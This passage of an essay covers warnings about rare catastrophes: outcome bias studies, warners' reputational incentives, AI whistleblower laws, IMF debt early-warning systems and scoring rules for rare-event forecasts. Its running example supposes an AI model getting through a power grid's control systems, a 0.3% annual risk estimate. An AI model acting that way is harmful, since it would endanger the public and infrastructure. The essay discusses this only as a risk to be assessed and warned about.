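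An outside check can restore much of a warning's lost credibility. If an independent reviewer would confirm 90% of sound warnings and 20% of unsound ones, a confirmation should raise the listener's estimate that the warning is sound from 27% to 63%. But if the developer could privately ask three such reviewers and publish only a favourable review, at least one of them would confirm an unsound warning about half the time, so a published confirmation should raise the estimate only to 43%. Anthropic's veto over METR's review of the August rating raises the same problem.

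In this case there was other outside evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't need to attract investors, disclosed one of the incidents behind the higher rating. METR's November review suggested that Anthropic had, if anything, understated how much AI was speeding up its research. A company that wanted to exaggerate its models' power would probably not have claimed less than an outside reviewer thought plausible.

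## Outcome bias and the reluctance to warn

An evaluator with nothing to sell may be tempted to keep quiet. After a warning of a 0.3% annual risk, the year will very probably pass without a catastrophe, and people who paid for precautions may blame the evaluator for wasting their money. They may do so even if they know the warning was reasonable, because people tend to judge decisions by how they turned out, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias.

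### The same operation with two endings

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated the bias in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when told that the man had died.

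The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven thought not, but those seven had also rated the successes higher.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed, so a later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people judged a man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

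Outcomes also affected whom people trusted with the next decision. In the last experiment, 111 students considered letting a classmate choose between decks of cards for them. Some read that the classmate had won with an unfamiliar deck and then switched to an ordinary one, while others read that the classmate had lost before switching. Switching made more sense after a loss, since the loss was evidence that the unfamiliar deck was poor. Yet 13 students became more willing to trust the winner and only one became less willing. For the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

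Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap slightly larger than the standard deviation, or typical spread, of people's ratings (d = 1.10). The gap was smaller when the patient made the decision himself (d = 0.77), because people were more forgiving of his failures than of the physician's. A warner who persuades a government to spend public money may, like the physician, be judged more harshly.

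The replication tested only one medical case and had no version without an outcome, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. It also casts doubt on the idea that people fall short of their own standards. Only 44 participants thought that outcomes shouldn't count. They still showed the bias (d = 0.64, with a wide 95% interval of 0.21 to 1.08), but almost everyone else saw nothing wrong with considering the result. So an evaluator can't assume that critics will ignore a year without a catastrophe just because someone reminds them to.

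### When the outcome is fair evidence

It is often reasonable to consider the outcome when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can learn something about it from the result. This matters most when decision-makers have a lot of private information and a reason to misrepresent it, as a company assessing its own products might.

A result can also reveal competence. Suppose one launch team in ten is careless, and careless teams lose one flight in 100 while careful ones lose one in 10,000. If you know only that a team has just lost a spacecraft, the chance that it was careless rises from 10% to 92%. If its flight went well, the chance falls only to 9.9%.

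A disaster that follows a reassurance is a good reason to investigate whoever gave it, as Italian prosecutors did after the L'Aquila earthquake, but a year without a disaster is no reason to investigate someone who warned of a 0.3% risk. People show outcome bias when they already know what the warner knew and still think less of the warner because of the outcome.

### What a warner can expect to lose

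Suppose a warner's reputation suffers damage W if they warn and nothing happens, and damage S if they stay silent and the catastrophe occurs. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, and the warner cares only about reputation, they should warn when pS is greater than (1 − p)W, or

p > W / (W + S).

If silence before a disaster would damage a warner's career ten times as much as a reputation for alarmism, speaking up serves that career only when the risk is above 9%. At a risk of 0.3%, silence would have to be more than 332 times as damaging. The size of the catastrophe makes little difference to this calculation, because the damage to one person's career is limited however many people die. Society's threshold for a warning, the cost-loss ratio, falls as the possible loss grows, but the warner's own threshold may not.

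Reputation seems to matter to real warners, although they also care about other people and some would expect credit for being right. One forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) described "a reputational risk to being wrong". Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argues that scientists who identify new technological risks may face disapproval both as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), on the legal problem of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, argues that a physicist with private doubts had nothing to gain from raising an objection they expected to be ignored, and that if they expected it to succeed, they could also expect blame for ruining the best opportunity in a generation, even if the objection was right.

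The most respected experts may be the most cautious. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) presents a formal model in which advisers with better reputations set a higher bar for recommending a risky action, because a visible failure would hurt them more. The model isn't about warnings, but a well-known safety institute could plausibly be more reluctant than an obscure blogger to publish a speculative risk estimate of 0.3%.

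### Ten studies of reluctance

In *Crying wolf* (2024), Caviola, Coleman and colleagues tested this reluctance in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. The virus would kill millions of people if it emerged, but they could recommend a $10 billion vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Even if the virus would kill only one million, the vaccine would cost $200,000 per expected death prevented, so the case for warning was strong. The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public and half that they would remain anonymous, and assured everyone that decision-makers would take them seriously.

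Other studies compared an unlikely disaster with a likely but smaller one. For example, one storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people and another had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was about the same.

| Participants | What they rated | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 397 Americans | Willingness to warn of the virus, from 1 to 7 | 4.56 in public, 5.25 anonymously |
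| 539 Americans | Willingness to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously | 3.67 for the 1% storm, 3.24 for the 99% storm |
| 498 elected local officials | Preference for signing an article about a loss of revenue, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 for a 1% chance of losing $100 million, 4.14 for a 99% chance of losing $1 million |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism for warning of an AI risk | 3.56 for an unlikely, severe risk, 2.96 for a likely, milder one |

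The researchers repeated the storm study with 381 people in China, who were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they read about.

Other participants were much more willing to warn of an unlikely risk if someone else already had, because they would then share any blame. They were also more willing when the evidence was objective, as with an asteroid that anyone could see. Someone who warns of a speculative risk asks people to trust their personal judgement, and so is more open to blame if nothing happens.

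The fear of blame was justified, because judges and lawyers thought a decision to warn was less justifiable when the danger had not materialised than when it had. Legal training evidently doesn't remove outcome bias, which is worrying because courts usually consider such decisions only after the outcome is known.

### How much the studies can show

These participants said what they would do in an imagined situation, and the differences were modest. Anonymity raised the average willingness to warn by 0.69 points on a seven-point scale. Even without it, participants leaned slightly towards warning, with an average above the midpoint of 4. The officials leaned clearly towards signing their names, even when the loss was unlikely. These averages don't measure how many experts keep quiet about a real danger in practice.

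Another weakness of the comparisons between unlikely and likely risks is that the unlikely disaster was always the bigger one. Some people may have wanted anonymity because warning of a storm that could kill 100 million people would bring them far more attention. Also, the AI researchers rated how much they would worry about criticism, but that worry may not have stopped them from warning.

The experiments could also understate the problem, because it is easier to give a warning in a questionnaire, and none of the participants had an employer who might dismiss them. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* offers some evidence from real work. It surveyed field epidemiologists, and 24 of them (42.9%) agreed that fear of punishment or blame had a high impact on outbreak reporting, while 39.3% thought the same of pressure not to report. But these were opinions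 about why outbreaks go unreported, not a count of missing reports. Some officials also feared blame for failing to prevent the outbreak, which is different from the fear of looking alarmist. I think the studies together make it likely that fear of blame suppresses some warnings of small risks, but they give little idea of how many.

### Making it easier to speak up

Anonymous channels have the most direct experimental support, and Caviola and colleagues recommend them. In the formula above, anonymity reduces W to nearly zero. But the experiment tested only whether people would use such a channel, not whether anyone would listen, since the researchers promised participants an audience. In practice, readers would want to know whether the warner had relevant expertise or a grudge. An organisation running the channel could check both and publish what it found without naming the warner. It could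 also give each warner a permanent pseudonym, so that readers could follow their record. In *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, Katja Grace proposes that people keep such records for warners in general by collecting and scoring their predictions. Anonymity protects warners less in a small field, where colleagues may recognise the argument.

Scheduled reports can protect experts who give warnings without hiding who they are. If an institution asks its experts every three months to list each risk they see, including the speculative ones, with a probability for each, an expert who writes "0.3%" is only answering a question. Nobody has to decide that a worry is serious enough to interrupt everyone else. None of the ten studies tested this, and it could easily produce long lists that nobody reads. Asking for the change in each probability since the last report would help, because readers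 could go straight to the risks that had risen.

Joint statements divide the blame among the signatories and spare anyone from having to go first. In a simulation, Caviola and colleagues showed how the people who are most worried, or least concerned about their reputations, can start a cascade by warning first and making it safer for others. The same process could spread a mistaken warning. Later signatories may be responding to the earlier names rather than the evidence, so a hundred signatures may represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. The organisers could avoid this by collecting everyone's estimates privately before sharing any of them, then publishing the whole range. The swine flu advisers of 1976 kept their estimates to themselves, but they could have published them this way without exposing any one adviser.

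The easiest remedy is to state the probability. When a risk did not materialise, participants trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the warner had specified how likely it was. In the power-grid warning, the evaluator also gives the 99.7% chance that nothing will happen.

### Judging the decision without the outcome

Assessors can avoid outcome bias if they don't know the outcome. A hospital could remove the outcome from a patient's file before asking other doctors to review the treatment. This is harder with a warning of catastrophe, because any reviewer in 2028 will know whether a large country lost power for a week in 2027. The review should therefore happen soon after the warning, before there is an outcome. An evaluator could send outside reviewers the test results, the calculations and the proposed precautions within a month of the warning, and publish their verdict immediately.

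If a review has to come after the outcome is known, telling reviewers to ignore the outcome or giving them the original probability isn't enough. Baron and Hershey's participants showed outcome bias even though they had the probabilities and most of those the researchers questioned agreed that outcomes were irrelevant. Having reviewers study the warner's reasons first may help. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Sezer and colleagues (2016) in which people showed less outcome bias after focusing on the decision-maker's intentions.

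Reviewers could also grade the same decision twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, students who saw both versions rated them the same 46% of the time, often because they remembered their earlier answer. This method makes reviewers' inconsistencies obvious to them, though it doesn't show whether a rating is right.

### Legal protection and the OpenAI dismissals

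Employees who warn about their own company's products risk more than embarrassment. Price argues that good institutions should protect unwelcome expert advice, and that hospital managers, for example, should not be able to overrule their consultants on critical care. AI companies have no such rule, but some state laws now give their employees limited protection.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing safety staff who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. New York's general whistleblower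 law also covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

It is unclear whether a rise in risk from 0.1% to 0.3% would count as a substantial danger. The employee's lawyer could point out that the expected loss from the blackout had grown by $2 billion a year, and the company's lawyer that there was a 99.7% chance of no blackout. If the case came to court after a year without a blackout, the company's argument would probably seem stronger than it should. Lawmakers could remove much of the doubt by defining a substantial danger by both the probability and the size of the harm.

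The reporting duties mostly apply once something has gone wrong. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These rules wouldn't require anyone to report a higher risk estimate from a laboratory test. California also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. That requirement is closer to the scheduled report described above.

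On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company's stated objection was to how communication with METR, the outside evaluator, was handled, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

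Outsiders and many employees can't tell from these statements which account is right, so those employees have to guess what would happen to them if they spoke to an evaluator. The dismissals could therefore discourage warnings even if OpenAI's account is accurate. SB 53 offers these employees little reassurance, because its list of protected recipients doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. A company that wants outside scrutiny could publish rules on what its staff may tell evaluators, and let someone other than their managers decide disputed cases.

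### People who gain from alarm

Some people have the opposite incentive. One interviewee in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* spoke of people "in the business of alarmism", who may lose donations and status if their supporters become less worried. A pundit may also gain attention as soon as a warning appears, whatever happens later. If that gain is larger than W, the damage from a warning that comes to nothing, the pundit benefits from warning of any risk, however small. The public may then hear mainly from people who enjoy raising the alarm, while careful experts stay silent. If audiences learn to distrust warnings in general, they will have some reason to, and careful experts will find it even harder to speak up.

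Protection from blame could make this worse. Caviola and colleagues' first study can't show whether it would, because every participant had to imagine sincerely believing in the 5% risk. A real anonymous channel would also be open to people who had made up a number or wanted to damage a competitor. But anonymity also prevents fame, so it should put off people who mainly want attention.

The best safeguard is to hold people who give warnings responsible for their reasoning but not blame them for the outcome. California's "reasonable cause" test roughly does this, because it depends on what the employee had grounds to believe and not on whether a catastrophe followed. An organisation could apply the same test by requiring every warning to include its evidence and calculations. An evaluator found to have invented the 0.3% should lose credibility even if the blackout happened the following week.

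## Government debt crises: weighing missed crises against false alarms

Sovereign risk is the chance that a government will fail to pay its debts. Such failures are rare in any one country, but economists can study many countries at once. If every country had a 2% chance of a crisis each year, one country would have about two crises a century, while a hundred countries would have about two a year between them. Economists can therefore test a warning system on many past crises, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes. Kaminsky (2000), for example, examined 102 financial crises in 20 countries.

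Unlike an earthquake warning, a debt warning can affect whether the predicted event happens. It can frighten investors into causing a debt crisis, or push a government into preventing one.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A widely used method was designed for currency crises, in which a country's money suddenly loses much of its value, but it works the same way for debt crises. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed monitoring indicators, such as exports, that tend to behave unusually before a crisis. When an indicator passes a chosen threshold, economists treat this as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

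Suppose economists test a debt indicator on 1,000 past cases, each of them one country in one year. A crisis followed within two years in 50 cases, and the other 950 were quiet. The economists try a strict threshold, which the indicator seldom passes, and a loose one. With invented counts, the results might be:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (signal, then crisis) | 20 | 40 |
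| Missed crises | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms | 38 | 190 |
| Quiet cases with no signal | 912 | 760 |
| Share of crises missed | 60% | 20% |
| Share of quiet cases with a false alarm | 4% | 20% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The noise-to-signal ratio is

share of quiet cases with a false alarm / share of crises with a hit.

For the strict threshold, the ratio is 4% / 40%, or 0.10. A lower ratio is better, and an indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless because it signals as often before quiet periods as before crises. The strict threshold therefore does better on this measure.

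A system can score well on the ratio while issuing almost no warnings. If the economists raised the threshold until the indicator signalled only once, and a crisis happened to follow, the ratio would be zero, the best possible value, even though the system had missed 49 of 50 crises.

Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found that the method did fairly well at anticipating some of the crises of 1997 and 1998. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* summarises the method's weaknesses, including many false alarms and an inability to predict exactly when a crisis would come.

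### How much worse it is to miss a crisis

Later researchers let policymakers decide how much each kind of error matters. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, ranked indicators with a loss function, a formula that combines both errors into one score. The usual version is

loss = θ × share of crises missed + (1 − θ) × share of quiet cases with a false alarm,

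where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on missed crises. If θ is 0.5, the strict threshold in the table has a loss of 0.32 and the loose one has a loss of 0.20, so the loose one is better. If θ is 0.2, the strict threshold's loss falls to about 0.15 while the loose one's stays at 0.20, and the ranking reverses. A policymaker with that weight would do equally well to ignore the loose threshold's signals altogether, since missing every crisis would also give a loss of 0.20.

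With a weight of 0.5, this formula treats one missed crisis as being as bad as 19 false alarms, because there are 19 quiet cases for each crisis. Sarlin therefore added the frequency of crises to the formula in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*. A weight of 0.5 then treats a missed crisis and a false alarm as equally bad. With the invented counts, the strict threshold would produce 68 errors and the loose one 200, while a policymaker who ignored both would make only 50.

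Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, objected that small changes in the weight can then change the result too much. This would be a serious problem for very rare catastrophes, where the weight has to be close to 1. A weight of 0.99 makes a missed catastrophe as bad as 99 false alarms, and 0.999 makes it as bad as 999.

Policymakers could avoid the confusion by stating how many false alarms they consider as bad as one missed crisis, much as the cost-loss ratio compares the cost of a precaution with a loss. In the example, the loose threshold is best if a missed crisis is more than 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and the strict one is best if it is between 1.9 and 7.6 times as bad. Below 1.9, neither is worth using. Two people may therefore prefer different systems even if they agree about how accurate each one is.

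### The error rates of the IMF's system

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors others for signs of trouble. Its old system for monitoring countries that borrow mainly from markets performed poorly. According to the IMF's *Review of the Debt Sustainability Framework for Market Access Countries* (2021), the indicators for total debt and for yearly borrowing needs both failed to signal in 57% of recent crises. If staff had treated any red indicator as an alarm, they would have missed only 12% of crises but raised false alarms in 68% of quiet cases. If they had waited for every indicator to turn red, they would have missed every crisis. Staff could also apply their own judgement, but it did not improve on the indicators.

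The new system estimates the probability of "sovereign stress" within one to two years, using information such as a country's debt, its foreign reserves and its history of crises. Staff set the boundary for a "high" risk so that about 10% of past quiet cases would be above it, and the boundary for a "low" risk so that about 10% of past crises would be below it. The IMF's *Staff Guidance Note on the Sovereign Risk and Debt Sustainability Framework* (2022) puts these boundaries at probabilities of 19.5% and 6.3%. The 2021 review counted what had followed each signal:

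| Signal | Followed by stress | Not followed by stress | Share followed by stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 1,034 | 2% |
| Moderate | 50 | 257 | 16% |
| High | 80 | 120 | 40% |

In 120 cases, a high signal was followed by quiet. These false alarms made up only 9% of quiet cases but 60% of high signals, because quiet cases outnumbered crises by almost ten to one. The gap between the two percentages would be wider for a rarer catastrophe.

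Economists call all 120 cases false alarms, although a high signal indicates only a 40% chance of stress. The 10% target for missed crises covers only crises that the system rated low. The system rated another 50 crises moderate, so it gave a high signal before only 55% of crises.

These results probably overstate the system's accuracy, because staff tested it on the same cases they had used to set the boundaries. The evidence for the IMF's five-year tool is weaker, because the test included only 11 crises. The tool rated two of them (18%) as low risk, compared with the intended 10%. Stress is also a much broader category than default. It includes large IMF loans and some periods of high inflation, which is partly why the IMF counted 146 cases.

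Even so, readers can find out what the IMF means by "low" and how often stress followed that rating, which tells them more than Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" does. An AI evaluator could at least publish the boundaries between its risk ratings.

The IMF and the World Bank use a different system for low-income countries, with different weights on the two errors. Finance for Development Lab's *The Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2024) criticises their choice to put more weight on avoiding missed crises than on avoiding false alarms. That choice could be right if a missed crisis does far more damage, but a country wrongly rated risky may find it harder to borrow for roads or schools. Better debt data would not remove the trade-off entirely. As the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, some governments default with fairly little debt, while others carry a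 great deal without apparent difficulty.

Private rating agencies also grade governments' debts, and their records depend on which event they are supposed to predict. S&P cut Greece's rating to "junk" in late April 2010, almost two years before Greece restructured its debts but only days before European governments and the IMF agreed to rescue the country. The cut was therefore an early warning of default but a very late warning of the crisis. S&P was even later with South Korea in 1997. It gave the country its fourth-highest rating until October and cut it to junk in December, after the IMF had agreed to a rescue.

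### How a warning can change the risk

A late downgrade can also make a crisis worse. Governments usually repay old debts by borrowing again, so they depend on investors' confidence. Suppose a government's debt equals a year of national income, and a fifth of it falls due each year. If a warning leads investors to demand three extra percentage points of interest, the government's yearly interest bill grows by 0.6% of national income after one year and 3% after five. The government may then be unable to pay debts it could have paid at the old rate. If investors refuse to lend at all, the crisis begins immediately.

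Events in 2012 suggest that fear alone can raise borrowing costs. In July, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Italy's and Spain's borrowing costs then fell a long way even though their debts had not, and the bank never used the bond-buying programme it announced soon afterwards. However, when S&P downgraded the United States in August 2011, American borrowing costs fell because nervous investors bought US government bonds for safety, a response that a smaller country could not count on.

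None of this measures the effect of an IMF warning, which officials have disagreed about. GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians' minds, officials hope* reports a discussion of an IMF exercise on "unlikely but plausible" financial disasters. Jean-Pierre Landau, deputy governor of the French central bank, feared that publishing the findings might cause the crisis officials were worried about. Jonathan Ostry, who led the exercise, agreed that this was a real concern. Stephen Cecchetti, of the Bank for International Settlements, instead thought warnings were "unlikely to be heeded", because acting on them means stopping people from making money.

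Whether to publish a warning depends on how likely it is to lead to reform rather than panic. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 10%, and a warning would lower it to 4% if it led to reform but raise it to 40% if it led to panic. Publishing then reduces the risk only if reform is more than five times as likely as panic, because reform removes six percentage points of risk and panic adds 30.

A public warning can affect whether a crisis happens, which makes the warning harder to judge afterwards. A crisis soon after the warning is weaker evidence that the warner was right, because the warning may have helped to cause it. If the government reforms and no crisis follows, the warning may look like a false alarm even if it helped to prevent the crisis, a problem known as the prevention paradox.

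### Public or confidential warnings

The IMF gives its near-term risk ratings to its Executive Board, which represents member governments, but removes them all from the published reports. The IMF's *Modification to the Transparency Policy* (2022) explains that if only the alarming ratings were removed, investors would treat a missing rating as bad news. In the test data, about 9% of all cases were followed by stress, compared with 40% of those with a high signal. Investors could infer the higher figure from a missing rating if the IMF hid only the high signals, but not when it hides every near-term rating.

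The board planned to reconsider this rule after 12 months, but it was still in force in July 2026, when the IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) described these deletions to staff as mandatory. Such deletions are now common. The IMF's *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) found deletions in 38% of the country reports published for 2023, but in only 15% excluding the mandatory ones for the debt framework.

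Keeping the near-term rating secret can distort the medium-term rating, which the IMF still publishes. Investors might guess the secret rating if staff called a country's overall risk high while every published rating was lower. In its 2022 guidance, the IMF therefore tells staff in that position to "strongly consider" whether the near-term danger could last longer, and to rate the medium-term risk high. An outsider who later checks the medium-term ratings won't know which ones staff raised for this reason.

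In 2021, IMF staff also set out the case for publishing everything. Publication would protect them from political pressure, help ensure that they treated countries equally, and protect the IMF's reputation by showing that it had warned in time. Several board members wanted full publication immediately. The IMF already publishes its risk ratings for low-income countries, so publication is possible. But those countries depend less on market investors, so a panic would harm them less.

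A confidential warning makes sense if publishing it would add to the danger and the people who receive it can reduce that danger. They also need a reason to act, and a finance minister facing an election may prefer to do nothing. The warner could plan to go public if nothing has changed by a set date. The IMF could also publish each near-term rating after three years, when the period it covers has ended. Investors would have little reason to panic about an old rating, and outsiders could finally check the IMF's record.

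The evaluator in the running example has a similar problem, because a detailed account of how a model gets through a power grid's control systems could help attackers. The evaluator could give those details only to grid operators and publish the 0.3% estimate, which is of little use to an attacker.

### Warnings about US federal debt

People have warned for decades that the US government's debt will cause a crisis. Federal debt held by investors grew from about 35% of national income in 2007 to about 100% in 2025. All three major rating agencies have removed the country's top rating: S&P in 2011, Fitch in 2023 and Moody's in 2025. No debt crisis has followed, but many warnings gave neither a date nor a probability, so it is hard to say whether this counts against them.

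IMF reports have described US debt as "on an unsustainable path under current policies", a phrase that the 2021 review acknowledged readers could misunderstand. Under the IMF's formal definition, debt is unsustainable only if no feasible policy could stabilise it without exceptional help, such as lenders accepting less than they are owed. Being on an "unsustainable path" means only that debt will keep growing relative to the economy if policies stay the same, and ordinary tax rises or spending cuts might be enough to stop that growth.

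A statement like that can remain true for decades without a crisis. The warning no longer applies if the government changes its policies, as happened when it ran budget surpluses from 1998 to 2001. If the policies don't change, whoever gave the warning can always say the crisis is still to come.

People could have judged the warnings if they had included probabilities. Suppose one person had said every year from 1986 to 2025 that there was a 5% chance of a crisis that year, and another had said 0.5%. The chance of getting through all 40 years without a crisis was 13% if the first person was right and 82% if the second was. We can't do this calculation for someone who said only that the debt was unsustainable.

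A warner could instead give a 5% chance that the government will miss a payment by the end of 2035 because investors won't lend to it at a rate it can afford. This would exclude a payment missed because Congress had failed to raise the legal limit on borrowing, which could happen even if investors were eager to lend. The warner could give a separate probability for the case where tax and spending laws stay the same, so that the main forecast could still be checked after a reform.

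## Scoring rules for rare-event probabilities and warning levels

If an economist gives a 5% chance of a US debt crisis by the end of 2035, other people can grade that forecast using a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a score. Some formulas reward forecasters for publishing probabilities they don't believe, and forecasts of rare events are especially easy to distort in this way.

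### Formulas that reward honesty

Suppose an evaluator believes the chance of a catastrophe this year is q, and publishes the probability p. At the end of the year, a judge gives the evaluator a penalty that depends on p and on whether the catastrophe happened. The penalty formula is a proper scoring rule if publishing p = q minimizes the evaluator's expected penalty. It is strictly proper if every other p gives a larger expected penalty.

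The most obvious formula fails this test. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and a quiet year as 0, the judge could simply use the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The expected penalty is then

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p.

When q is below 50%, this is smallest at p = 0, so an evaluator who believed 0.3% would do best to publish zero.

Glenn Brier's solution, published in 1950, was to square the distance. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him as the first to look for a formula that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The Brier penalty is (1 − p)² if the catastrophe happens and p² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

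q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The evaluator can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q.

The log score uses the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty is −ln p after a catastrophe and −ln(1 − p) after a quiet year. As p increases, the expected penalty changes at the rate

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected penalty is again smallest at p = q. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its users with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

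### Grading 0.3% against 0.1%

In the running example, the evaluator forecasts 0.3% for the year and a critic keeps to the old estimate of 0.1%. Their penalties would be:

| Outcome | Forecast | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.0030 |
| Quiet year | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| Catastrophe | 0.3% | 0.994 | 5.81 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

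Under either score, the critic does better in a quiet year and the evaluator does better in a year with the catastrophe. But the Brier penalties differ by only 0.000008 in the quiet year and 0.004 in the catastrophe year. After a catastrophe, the log penalties differ by 1.10 (ln 3) because the evaluator's forecast was three times the critic's. If the forecasts had been 3% and 1%, the log gap after a catastrophe would be the same, but the Brier gap would be about ten times larger.

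Such small differences disappear when a judge averages Brier scores over many kinds of question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about coin-flip events and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the coin-flip events gets an average penalty of about 0.125. A forecaster who has no special knowledge of the rare events but is moderately good at the others gets about 0.1, and so looks better. The problem is worse for events with a 0.3% chance, because even perfect foresight would improve the average Brier penalty on those questions by only 0.003.

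The Brier score also penalizes a forecast of zero too lightly. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, illustrated this with a true probability of 0.1%, chosen to resemble the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. The expected Brier penalty depends only on how far a forecast is from the true probability, so zero does better than any forecast more than twice the true value. Someone who called the earthquake impossible would therefore have a lower expected penalty than someone who put the chance at 0.21%. Under the log score, the first forecaster's expected penalty would be infinite.

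*The problem with the Brier score* gives a similar example, in which a forecast of zero beats one of 25% when the truth is 10%, and concludes that nobody can trust the Brier score to pick the better of two forecasts. That conclusion is too harsh as a general verdict, because any score has to treat some errors as worse than others. In a large group of people who could each lose $1, cost-loss ratios might be spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with each person taking a precaution if the forecast is above their own ratio. The Brier penalty is then exactly twice the average amount they lose compared with having perfect foresight. Only one person in 500 has a ratio between 0.1% and 0.3%, so hardly anyone in this group would care which of those two forecasts was right.

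The log score corresponds to a different group, in which low ratios are much more common. It gives about as much weight to ratios between 0.01% and 0.1% as to those between 0.1% and 1%. This makes it better suited to catastrophes, where the possible loss is so large that many precautions are worth taking even at a tiny probability.

The log score also penalizes underestimating a rare event's probability more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true probability is 0.3%, forecasts of 0.1% and 0.5% have the same expected Brier penalty, but under the log score the expected penalty for the error is nearly three times as large for 0.1% as for 0.5%. Machete (2012) proved in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that, of two forecasts with equal and opposite errors, the less certain one gets the better expected log score. For a rare event, that is the higher forecast. Forecasters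 still have no reason to exaggerate, because 0.3% has the best expected score.

Judges should choose the score before they see the results. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

### Waiting 2,300 years for a verdict

The difference between two forecasters' total log penalties shows how strongly the record favours one over the other. It is the logarithm of the factor by which a listener should change the odds between them, the same odds that fall so slowly during quiet years. If 0.3% is right, the evaluator's expected gain on the critic each year is

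0.003 × ln(0.003 / 0.001) + 0.997 × ln(0.997 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0013.

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) explains that the expected log penalty is this divergence plus a part that comes from the event's own unpredictability, which no forecaster can avoid.

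Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to a total gain of ln 20, or about 3.0. At an expected gain of 0.0013 a year, the evaluator should expect to wait about 2,300 years for evidence that strong. If the critic's 0.1% is right instead, the critic should expect to wait about 3,300 years for equally strong evidence.

Even 2,300 years might not be enough to reach 20 to 1. The evaluator would need at least seven catastrophes in that time, and the chance of that is only slightly better than even. There is an 18% chance of four or fewer, in which case the record would slightly favour the critic, even though the critic is wrong.

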